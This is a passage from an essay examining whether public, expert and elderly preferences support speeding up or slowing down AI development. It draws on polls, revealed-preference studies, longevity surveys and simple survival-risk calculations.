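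The researchers were more divided than the public about pace. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 15.6% of researchers favoured much faster progress and 4.8% much slower. That year, hardly any members of the public wanted AI to speed up. If information explains the difference, better-informed people would expect more good from AI, keep most of their worries, want rules just as much and be more open to speed. But the difference may have other causes, because people who are excited about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and researchers' careers depend on AI.

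Researchers also disagree about the largest danger. Only 3% of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, and another 4% named alignment and control problems. A person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about misuse, so these shares are a lower limit on how many are concerned. The 2023 survey asked for a probability instead. On one version of the question the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean was also well above the median among the public, whose estimates were higher. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters in this way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same association, declined to take part because he thought the questions themselves promoted the idea of an existential threat.

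Specialists in AI safety worry far more about catastrophic risks from AI than other experts do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate these risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers in other areas averaged more than 3. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Either studying the dangers makes people more worried, as Soares would say, or worried people choose to study them. Still, 77% of all the experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

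Researchers answered these surveys before the advances and accidents of 2026, so the results are already somewhat old. The people with the most recent knowledge work at the leading companies and have used models the public has not seen. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Two months earlier, company leaders had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

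Unlike Soares, these employees were not trying to sell a book, and many of them would lose money if their companies slowed down, so their doubts are better evidence than a campaigner's that a well-informed person can want slower AI. The leaders' calls are harder to interpret, because rules that bind everyone can also protect a company from its rivals. The employees mainly fear the release of models that already exist. This fits Bostrom's plan of pausing once researchers have the actual system to study, and it doesn't imply that the employees think AI research has gone too fast from the start. It is also unclear how many employees have these doubts, beyond "many." A confidential survey that asked staff at both companies the same questions Pew and AP-NORC asked the public would show whether the people who know most about these systems are closer to Barnett or to the average voter.

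## What people's choices show

Barnett describes himself as "essentially a preference utilitarian", so he can't dismiss living people's wishes as mere opinion. But he infers those wishes from behaviour, as economists do, rather than from polls. He looks at what people buy, what they save for and which dangers they accept, and thinks these choices show a strong concern for staying alive and a weak one for the survival of humanity. If he is right, a preference theorist could count wishes directly and still favour speed.

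### The price of a year's delay

Barnett defended this view against Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in the comments under Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Another commenter had just used revealed preference to argue against the advocates of speed, pointing out that many of them don't pay for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival), which might save them without hurrying AI. Barnett answered that he could not persuade everyone on Earth to sign up, and that saving billions of people from ageing might be worth a tiny increase in existential risk.

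Greenblatt replied that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk, so rushing would add more than a tiny amount. He also guessed that, by common-sense standards, the smallest cut in risk that would justify a year's delay is nearer 0.1 percentage points than one point, because people care more about their children, and about humanity having a future, than about defeating ageing. He said most people seem to accept death after a reasonably long and healthy life, though he doesn't share that attitude. Barnett thought this figure was nearer one point, about what the break-even rule requires for an average person.

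The difference greatly affects how long someone should wait. Suppose the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, so the first year of waiting cuts it by one percentage point. Someone who demands a full point of risk reduction for each year of waiting should launch now, while someone who demands a tenth of a point should wait about 22 years. The table adds two lower figures from the same discussion.

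| Cut in risk demanded for a year's delay | Whose estimate | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Barnett, for common sense | 10% | None |
| 0.1 points | Greenblatt, for common sense | 1% | 22 years |
| 0.01 points | Habryka, for society | 0.1% | 44 years |
| 0.002 points | Greenblatt, for his own values | 0.02% | 59 years |

Habryka doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner. Greenblatt was less sure, since governments seem to tolerate large nuclear risks that they could reduce by making some sacrifices. He also suspected that people might object more to adding a risk by speeding up than to leaving the same risk in place by not slowing down. He reached his own very low figure by assuming that the only harm from delay is the deaths it causes. Once he allowed for wars and other shocks that might make a later launch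 more dangerous, he was willing to wait only if each year of delay cut the risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points.

Barnett based his estimate on what people do. Individuals spend heavily on health care and societies spend heavily on medical research, while explicit efforts to prevent human extinction get very little money. If people cared much about the distant future, he argued, the US government would probably owe less and Americans would save more. If they valued humanity's flourishing separately from that of people alive today, birth rates would probably not have fallen so sharply. He granted that none of these facts was conclusive by itself.

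Greenblatt answered that the same method would show that people hardly care about dying of old age. By his reckoning, research on defeating ageing gets even less money than preventing catastrophes, and many people pass up things that would lengthen their lives considerably. He thought people's behaviour does show that they care much more about children living full lives than about old people avoiding death. If so, the deaths that count most during a year's delay are those of people who die young. He therefore started from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halved it to allow for people's greater concern for children, which gives roughly 0.1%. He had little sympathy for using revealed preferences in this way, and offered the figure mainly to show where Barnett's method would lead.

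Barnett conceded that very little money is set aside specifically for anti-ageing research, and that society does not seem to treat curing ageing as a goal. But he thought Greenblatt had overstated the point. Ageing is an accumulation of many kinds of damage, and much ordinary medicine tries to prevent or repair that damage in older people. Campaigns against smoking slowed the ageing of smokers' lungs, though nobody advertised them that way. He predicted that most people would eagerly pay large sums for a treatment that demonstrably slowed ageing, and that voters would want to subsidise it.

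Greenblatt mostly agreed and said he had partly changed his mind, because society's concern for older people's lives was substantial. He had already accepted that people's behaviour shows little concern for the very long run. He had used "humanity having a future" to mean something nearer, such as today's children growing up and living normal lives, and the same for at least several generations. He still guessed that people would say preventing the death of a child or young adult matters five to ten times as much as letting someone live to 130, but he doubted that health budgets would clearly reflect this.

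Barnett's comparison of budgets is also weak because private spending on AI safety would be low whether or not people cared about extinction. The world spent $9.8 trillion on health in 2021, about a tenth of its income, according to *Awareness, knowledge, and motivations about lifespan, healthspan, and Healthy Longevity Medicine*. But a woman who buys heart medicine noticeably lowers her own chance of dying. If she gives the same money to AI safety research, she lowers everyone's risk, including her own, by an amount too small to notice. Even people terrified of extinction have little reason to spend much of their own money on preventing it. Birth rates are ambiguous evidence too, since a couple with one child may care enormously about the world that child will live in.

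Barnett and Greenblatt probably disagreed more about the facts than about how much risk reduction would justify a pause, as Barnett suspected. Barnett put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at about 4%. Greenblatt thought a two-year pause at the right moment could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or perhaps a third. If such a pause could halve Barnett's 4%, the two-point reduction would be enough to justify it even by Barnett's standard. But, as in his exchange with Kokotajlo, Barnett doubted that a pause would reduce the risk by nearly that much.

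### Using AI and wanting more of it

More than a billion people now use AI. An advocate of speed might consider this better evidence of people's wishes than the Pew or AP-NORC polls, because people who thought AI was bad for them would presumably stop using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of inference for social media use in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They suspected that some people use TikTok and Instagram only because everyone around them does.

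They asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions. How much would we have to pay you to deactivate your account for four weeks if everyone else carried on as before? How much would we have to pay you if we were also asking the other participants at your university to deactivate theirs for payment? Would you pay, or want to be paid, to have all participants, including you, deactivate together? For the first question, the researchers would later draw a payment at random and offer it to a student only if her answer showed that she would accept it, so she had no reason to exaggerate. The joint deactivation would go ahead if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

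| Average answer from users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Quit while others are asked to quit for pay | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Judged by the first row, the students gained a lot from both platforms. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A person is in one when she is better off using the product given that others use it, but would be better off still if nobody did. The value that economists usually measure compares using the product with being left out:

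value of using it = value of its existence − value of being left out

For the average TikTok user, the first term is $55 and the second is −$24, so the third must be −$79. That user would be $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than on a campus where nobody has it, which means that most of what looked like enjoyment was relief at not being excluded.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps, which people mostly use alone, to check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or objected to other people staring at their phones. Users wanted map apps to exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in their later summary, *Product market traps in social media*, that only 5% would prefer a world without them. They also asked people who wished a platform gone why they still used it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by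 40% of such TikTok users and 76% of such Instagram users.

The averages make the evidence for a trap look more uniform than it is. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with the 60% whose answers about money implied that preference. Many students also doubted that the joint deactivation would happen, putting the chance at about 45% for Instagram. This doubt probably didn't cause the result, because students who thought the deactivation more likely valued the platform's existence even less. But college students may feel social pressure more than most people do, and four weeks without an app is a small change compared with a different pace of AI.

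Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), a team with some of the same members, ran a similar test on AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Parents gave one price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was about $11, or more than 60%, higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

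All the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they are using it. Half also read about an experiment in which students who had used AI later scored nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning without it. This warning changed the parents' beliefs, but they offered about the same price for the subscription as the others did. It also made them more likely to say they would prefer that no student could use AI, with 57% saying so compared with 44% of the other parents.

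These results are a problem for anyone who trusts purchases more than poll answers. The warned parents had learned something relevant, which showed in their opinion about a general rule but not in their spending. The survey question was therefore a better guide to their informed preferences than the sales figures.

In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI did not make parents less keen on a ban or raise their opinion of the product, which suggests that they did not take other families' use as a sign that AI was good. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents who favoured a ban why they still let their own child use AI, the most common kind of answer, given by about a fifth, was falling behind or similar pressures. The sample came from an online panel, and more than half of the parents who had not read the warning did not want a ban. The experiment therefore shows that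 people can buy AI while wishing that everyone had less of it, but not that most users feel trapped.

Avoiding AI doesn't prove that someone wants it gone. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), participants supported making such agents available to others more than they wanted to use them, in all 12 situations they considered. Wider use also hasn't brought wider approval everywhere. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares answers from before and after chatbots became popular. Across seven situations, the share who called the use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%.

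None of this counts against longer life, the main benefit in the argument for acceleration. One patient's recovery from cancer doesn't make her neighbours feel excluded, so medicine probably has more in common with map apps than with TikTok. An advocate of speed could concede that chatbots are a trap for many people and still say that people really want AI to help them live longer.

### Whether people want much longer lives

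Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports that in 2013, 56% of Americans would not want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 38% would. However, 68% thought most people would want the treatments. About half (51%) thought the treatments would be bad for society, and 83% of that group would not want them for themselves.

These answers are old, and 54% of respondents had never heard of the idea. They also had reasons for their answers besides a lack of interest in living. Two-thirds expected that only the wealthy would get the treatments, and as many thought scientists would offer them before fully understanding the health effects.

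Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) suspected that people refuse long lives because they imagine decades of frailty. For *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, they asked 1,000 Americans to choose between living to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. When promised a youthful mind or a youthful body but not both, about 65% chose 85. When promised both, 80% chose 120 or more, including 42% who wanted to live indefinitely. In a second survey of 1,500 people, a guarantee of health raised the share who wanted to reach 120 from 57% to 74%. The promise of health therefore makes people want longer lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the second survey found a much smaller shift.

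Bostrom assumes lasting good health, so the relevant questions are those in which people would have it. The answers support him, at least among Americans.

Answers from Singapore differ from those in the American survey. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2024 door-to-door survey that asked 2,003 adults how long they would want to live if they could keep the best possible physical and mental health forever. About 65% chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120. The answer options explain part of the difference. A person who wanted to live to 95 had to round down to 85 or up to 120 in the American survey, but could choose a range of 90 to 120 in Singapore. Even so, most respondents in Singapore wanted a roughly normal lifespan, even with the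 best possible health guaranteed. Rosenthal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people in Eastern countries tend to want shorter lives than people in Western ones. If this holds widely, it matters a good deal to a view that counts all living people equally, because most of them live in Asia.

Recent American surveys without a promise of perfect health also point to modest wishes. In September 2025, 8,750 adults told pollsters what age they would like to reach. The average answer was 91, and 29% wanted to reach 100, according to Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025). Take a woman of 40 who can otherwise expect to live to 80. If she has no use for any years after 91, a successful launch gives her 51 years worth having instead of 40, and she should prefer launching now to never launching only if

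(1 − x) · 51 > 40

which holds for a catastrophe risk x below about 22%. Bostrom's threshold with 1,400 years was 97%.

But she may be wrong about what she will want at 91. Like the very old hospital patients Bostrom cites, she might well value each extra year highly. No treatment yet offers lives of 120 years, so Barnett's prediction that people would rush to buy one is untested.

Hypothetical trade-offs are the nearest substitute. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,000 American adults for National Geographic. To get a safe, approved treatment that added ten healthy years to their lives, a third said they would give up alcohol, 16% would delay retirement and 15% would give up their favourite food. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. This fits Greenblatt's remark about how little people do to live longer, although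 someone who refuses to give up wine for ten more years might readily take a pill.

The respondents valued good health more than a longer life. Although 61% would stop their biological age at some year if they could, 64% would accept a shorter life to avoid physical and mental decline, and only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. After reading about possible dangers such as cancer, 48% wanted clinical trials of longevity treatments to proceed only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly. Many people apparently don't want to rush life extension, so advocates of faster AI may not win them over by connecting it with longer lives.

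### Small risks of death and large ones

Economists have a standard way of inferring from choices how much people will pay to stay alive. Suppose 1,000 workers would each give up $10,000 in pay to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed at work. Together they would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists say the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American government agencies use figures of about this size when they write safety rules, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. A value of $10 million implies that an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

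By this measure, extra wealth can justify very little risk. If getting advanced AI a year sooner raised the average American's income by a tenth for that year, the extra $8,500 would justify accepting at most a 0.085% chance of death. The argument for acceleration therefore has to rely on medical benefits to justify any larger risk.

The figure also undermines Barnett's inference from how little the world spends on preventing extinction. Jones calculates that, in most of his scenarios, people who cared only about their own survival would want to spend at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up even more, at least 10% of consumption each year, to avoid a risk near the bottom of experts' estimates. If the world spends less than selfish people should want, low spending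 can't be evidence that people care only about themselves. They may not believe in the danger, or may have no way to buy protection from it individually.

The rule works only when the risk is small enough that the payment would leave a person's life much as it was. At the same rate, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million and avoiding a 50% risk $5 million, but most people don't have that much to pay. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million, since they could never spend it. The same limit applies in Jones's model, where a simplified calculation suggests spending 40% of national income on AI safety for a decade, while the full solution gives 15.8%. The simplified calculation ignores that each remaining dollar becomes more valuable as people give up more of their income.

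Choices about small risks also can't reveal which large ones people would accept. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes survivors 55 times richer at a total risk of about one in three. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Jones set both versions to match the value that Americans put on a year of life today, so the same observed choices are consistent with either level of risk.

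Jones finds that people could reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also lowered death rates, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra money does. How much larger depends on how many extra years people want, and survey results on that differ.

One commenter under *Winning the power to lose* imagined giving a friend's six-year-old daughter an injection with a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200 years. If she would otherwise live to 80, the injection raises her expected remaining years from 74 to about 127. Almost every parent would still be furious, partly because no one asked them, but many would presumably refuse if asked. Extinction is worse than an individual death in one respect, because it would also kill the person's family, whereas a worker who takes a dangerous job can expect his family to survive him.

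Greenblatt guessed that by common-sense standards, even counting only people now alive, it would be right to put off AI indefinitely if AI were going to kill somewhere between 5% and 20% of them and waiting could not make it safer. He added that the figure might be much lower because typical people are quite averse to risk. He was unsure of the whole range because people almost never face such a choice.

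## Whether those with most to gain want AI sooner

How much risk is worth taking for a longer life depends on how much life a person has left. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. An advocate of speed might therefore hope that the old and the sick disagree with the majority in polls who want to wait. If they do, their wishes could be a reason to hurry.

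### What five years cost at 20 and at 80

Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and five more years of safety work would lower that to 9%. A 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying each year has a 99.7% chance of living another five years. Waiting raises her chance of being alive after the launch from 90% to 0.997 · 0.91, or about 90.7%. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year has a 77% chance of living another five years. Waiting lowers his chance of being alive after the launch from 90% to 0.774 · 0.91, or about 70%.

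The table adds a 50-year-old with a 0.4% yearly chance of death, and two cases in which the five years achieve more.

| Age | Launch now, 10% risk | In five years, 9% risk | In five years, 5% risk | In five years, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 90.7% | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 90% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| 80 | 90% | 70.4% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

The 80-year-old is worse off waiting five years even if the delay removes the danger completely. Waiting for perfect safety would benefit him only if today's risk were above about 23%. If the delay lowers the risk only to 9%, anyone whose yearly chance of death is above about 0.22% is worse off waiting, which includes many Americans in their thirties. If it lowers the risk to 5%, the threshold rises to about 1.1%, which people in rich countries reach at around 60.

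Illness has the same effect as age, so a 30-year-old with advanced cancer may have even more reason to hurry than the 80-year-old. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain, but in his models poverty hardly matters if the medicine is good, because a few decades of life today matter little compared with 1,400 years. Suppose two women each have 40 years left, and a successful launch would make life a quarter better for the comfortable one and four times as good for the poor one. With 1,400 years ahead of them, the comfortable woman should prefer launching now to never launching at any risk below about 98%, and the poor woman at any risk below about 99%. Poverty matters more if superintelligence would add only 20 years, when the limits are 47% and 83%.

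### What older people say

Older Americans do not seem to want AI sooner. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no difference between age groups in Pew's February 2026 survey. In polls reported by Axios, YouGov (2026) and Balara, the oldest group was the most cautious.

| Poll | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
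| Axios Harris, 2025 | Take time over AI, even if that delays breakthroughs | 74% | 91% |
| Pew, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 61–65% | 61–65% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put protecting the public before promoting innovation | 66% | 88% |

In the Axios Harris poll, caution did not rise steadily with age. Support for taking time was lowest among millennials, at 63%, compared with 77% among the older Generation X.

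Two other polls suggest the opposite. Balara reports that in December 2025, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than voters under 30 to favour rapid advancement, although majorities of both groups chose caution. But the Fox News (2025) question presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China, and Republicans and conservatives also leaned towards it, so the answers may have reflected national rivalry more than how many years respondents had left. Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older, the reverse of YouGov's finding in May.

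Some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance. A poll of 1,000 people may include only about 100 under 30, which gives a margin of error of about ten points for that group. The Fox News gap of 22 points in May is hard to explain by chance, but Pew's similar results across age groups suggest that age makes little difference to how people judge the pace of AI in general. Where the pollsters published percentages, a clear majority of the oldest group chose the cautious answer.

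But these groups are younger than the man in the calculation. The oldest baby boomers turned 79 in 2025, so the 91% includes nobody aged 80 or over. For a 66-year-old with a 1.5% yearly chance of death, a five-year delay that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would lower the chance of survival by only about two percentage points, and he or she could reasonably accept that for the sake of something else. The polls provide much less information about people in their eighties and nineties, who have far more at stake.

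### The poor and the sick

Pollsters have published little on how views about the pace of AI differ by income. YouGov found that 56% of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. But in the Fox News poll of December 2025, Balara reports, 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more thought AI would widen the income gap, compared with 37% of those earning less. Neither question was about speed. The closest evidence is the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, in which people with high incomes preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other people did. If poorer people wanted AI sooner, they should have shown the weaker preference for safety.

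No published poll seems to break down views on the pace of AI by respondents' health, and patients' groups do not seem to have asked their members about it. The closest evidence comes from surveys of disabled people. Clinical Services Journal describes a British survey for nuom, a health technology consultancy, in which 65% of disabled respondents thought AI in health care could put speed and efficiency ahead of the personal support some patients rely on. More than a third worried about being left behind. In another British poll, covered in FMJ's *Disabled People Key To AI Accessibility*, 20% of disabled adults did not think AI products could help disabled people and 18% did not know. British adults in general held similar views.

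Many disabled people already benefit from AI. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) found that disabled participants, especially blind and partially sighted ones, tended to use voice-activated AI for a wider range of tasks than other people, such as checking the news and dictating messages. But a blind woman of 30 may expect to live as long as anyone else her age, so we can infer little from her wishes about those of a man with terminal cancer. A survey of patients in cancer wards and residents of nursing homes would test Bostrom's claim better than any of these polls.

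### Why the old might want to wait

Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren. Suppose the 80-year-old has 20-year-old grandchildren and values each of their lives as much as his own. If a five-year delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, his chance of survival would fall by about 16.5 percentage points and each grandchild's would rise by about 4.7, so he would prefer the delay if he had at least four grandchildren. If the delay would cut the risk only to 9%, each grandchild would gain about 0.7 points, and he would need 29 grandchildren to prefer it. Love for grandchildren can therefore explain a wish to wait mainly among people who think waiting would make AI much safer.

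Distrust could also produce the pattern. When Fox News asked whom voters most trusted to regulate AI, 28% named the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Older voters leaned towards Congress and younger ones towards the industry. An old woman who does not trust the companies to regulate AI may want to give Congress time to act, and may also doubt that the companies would share a cure with people like her. Congress may not reassure her, however, since Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI.

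Doubt about cures in general is a weaker explanation. Quinnipiac University found in April 2025 that Americans thought AI would benefit medical advances, and the Health Foundation found that the British public on balance expects AI to improve the quality of care. By March 2026, though, Quinnipiac found Americans divided about AI's effect on health care.

Few older people expect AI to benefit them personally. Only 17% of those aged 65 and over told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on them over the next 20 years, compared with 26% of people aged 30 to 49. Another 29% of the older group were unsure. An 80-year-old who shared Bostrom's hopes should expect an enormous personal benefit, because few people that age will live another 20 years without AI's help. Gottfried and colleagues also found that only 20% of the older group had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of adults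 under 30, so many may never have encountered the idea that AI could lengthen their lives.

On its own, doubt that the medicine would work has to be extreme to justify waiting. Suppose the 80-year-old with no grandchildren has a constant 5% yearly chance of death, and the delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. If he wants all of the 1,400 years, he should prefer to launch now unless he thinks the medicine has less than about a 0.2% chance of working for him. If he wants only ten extra years, that threshold is about 30%. So a man who would like to reach 90 and thinks the treatments will probably come too late can want slower AI without being mistaken about his own interests.

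Similar shares of young and old people may say AI is moving "too fast" for different reasons. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Adults 65 and over were slightly less likely to expect this. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat worried about jobs that they or their families depend on. Young people may therefore be worried about work, while retired people, who have no job to lose, may be uneasy about a technology they hardly know.

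### Heads, strength and priority

When people's wishes differ, someone has to decide how to add them up. Imagine a village of 100 people, 70 aged 20 and 30 aged 80. They must choose between launching AI now, with a 10% risk of death, and launching it in five years, with a 5% risk. If everyone votes for their own best chance of survival, delay wins 70 to 30. But launching now leaves 90 people alive on average, while waiting leaves about 88, because the old lose more from the delay than the young gain.

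The table adds up the percentage points of survival that each group gains or loses by waiting, first weighting the groups equally and then giving one group double weight.

| Method | For delay | Against delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 70 | 30 | Wait |
| Strength of interest | 327 | 495 | Launch now |
| Strength, the old count double | 327 | 990 | Launch now |
| Strength, the young count double | 654 | 495 | Wait |

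If wishes are weighted by their strength, a minority can outweigh a large majority. With these risks, the old outweigh the young unless the young make up more than about 78% of the village. If the delay cut the risk only to 9%, the young would have to make up more than about 97% to outweigh the old.

This result holds only if a percentage point of survival is worth the same to a person of 80 as to a person of 20. That is plausible if the launch would give both 1,400 years. But if it would give everyone only ten extra years, and the 20-year-olds can otherwise expect another 60, each young person gains about three and a half years from waiting and each old person loses less than one. Delay then also wins easily when wishes are weighted by strength.

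The villagers also want only their own survival, which is where the example differs most from the polls. The old can outweigh the majority only if they disagree with it, and most older Americans apparently don't. Someone who counts interests can still say that speed would be better for them, but anyone who counts actual wishes has to find a different minority that wants speed badly enough. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, so the 8% would have to care eight times as much on average to balance the 64%. In Pew's poll, with 63% and 2%, they would have to care more than 30 times as much. A dying patient might well care that much, but nobody knows how many of the people who want faster AI are dying patients and how many are investors.

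Giving extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, requires deciding who they are. Bostrom thinks such priority generally favours an earlier launch, but the conclusion depends partly on how one measures a person's luck in length of life. He compares four measures:

- *Years left.* The old are worse off, which favours speed.
- *Years already lived.* The young are worse off, which favours delay. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example. Two people aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far.
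- *Total length of life.* In rich countries, Bostrom expects people of around 80 to have the shortest total lives, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and people of 100 have already passed the average. This favours speed.
- *A full cup.* Dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. This favours a significantly later launch, because the old have already had their share and the young could lose theirs.

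Bostrom thinks the full cup looks attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. His preference for total length of life also depends on judging people by how long they can expect to live. If priority instead goes to those whose lives turn out shortest, the worst off include the 20-year-olds who die in a failed launch, and giving them priority favours waiting.

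### Counting the whole world

The village has a much larger share of old people than the world does. At present rates, just under 4% of everyone alive would die during a five-year delay. If the delay halved a 10% risk, about 91% of today's population would survive both the delay and the launch, slightly more than the 90% who would survive a launch now. Both votes and strength of interest would then favour delay. If the risk fell only to 9%, fewer than 88% would survive both. Half the world is younger than about 31, so a vote based on survival alone might then be close, but strength of interest would clearly favour launching now.

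A count limited to rich countries can give a different result. About 1.2% of people in Germany and Japan die each year, compared with about 0.7% in India, where the population is much younger. If AI were launched now, 90% of people in each country would survive the launch. With the delay that halves the risk, nearly 92% of Indians would be alive after the launch but only about 89% of Germans and Japanese, so on these figures the average Indian gains from waiting and the average German loses.

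Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion about poor countries, arguing that poorer people have, if anything, more reason to hurry. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations. The gap is smaller when he compares the years people have left, because poor countries have younger populations, but it does not close. His conclusion is right for a choice between launching now and never, or for a delay of several decades. For a delay of a few years, the relevant figure is how many people die in those years. Poor people may still have more to gain in quality of life, provided that the new medicine and wealth reach them.

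Children make up more than a quarter of the world's population, and they have even more to gain from a safer launch than most adults do, except for infants in places where many die young. Pollsters hardly ever survey them. Among adults surveyed, the wish for caution seems strongest in some of the countries where people would lose the most by waiting. Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for safety in Germany than in India, although Germans are older on average and so have more reason to hurry.
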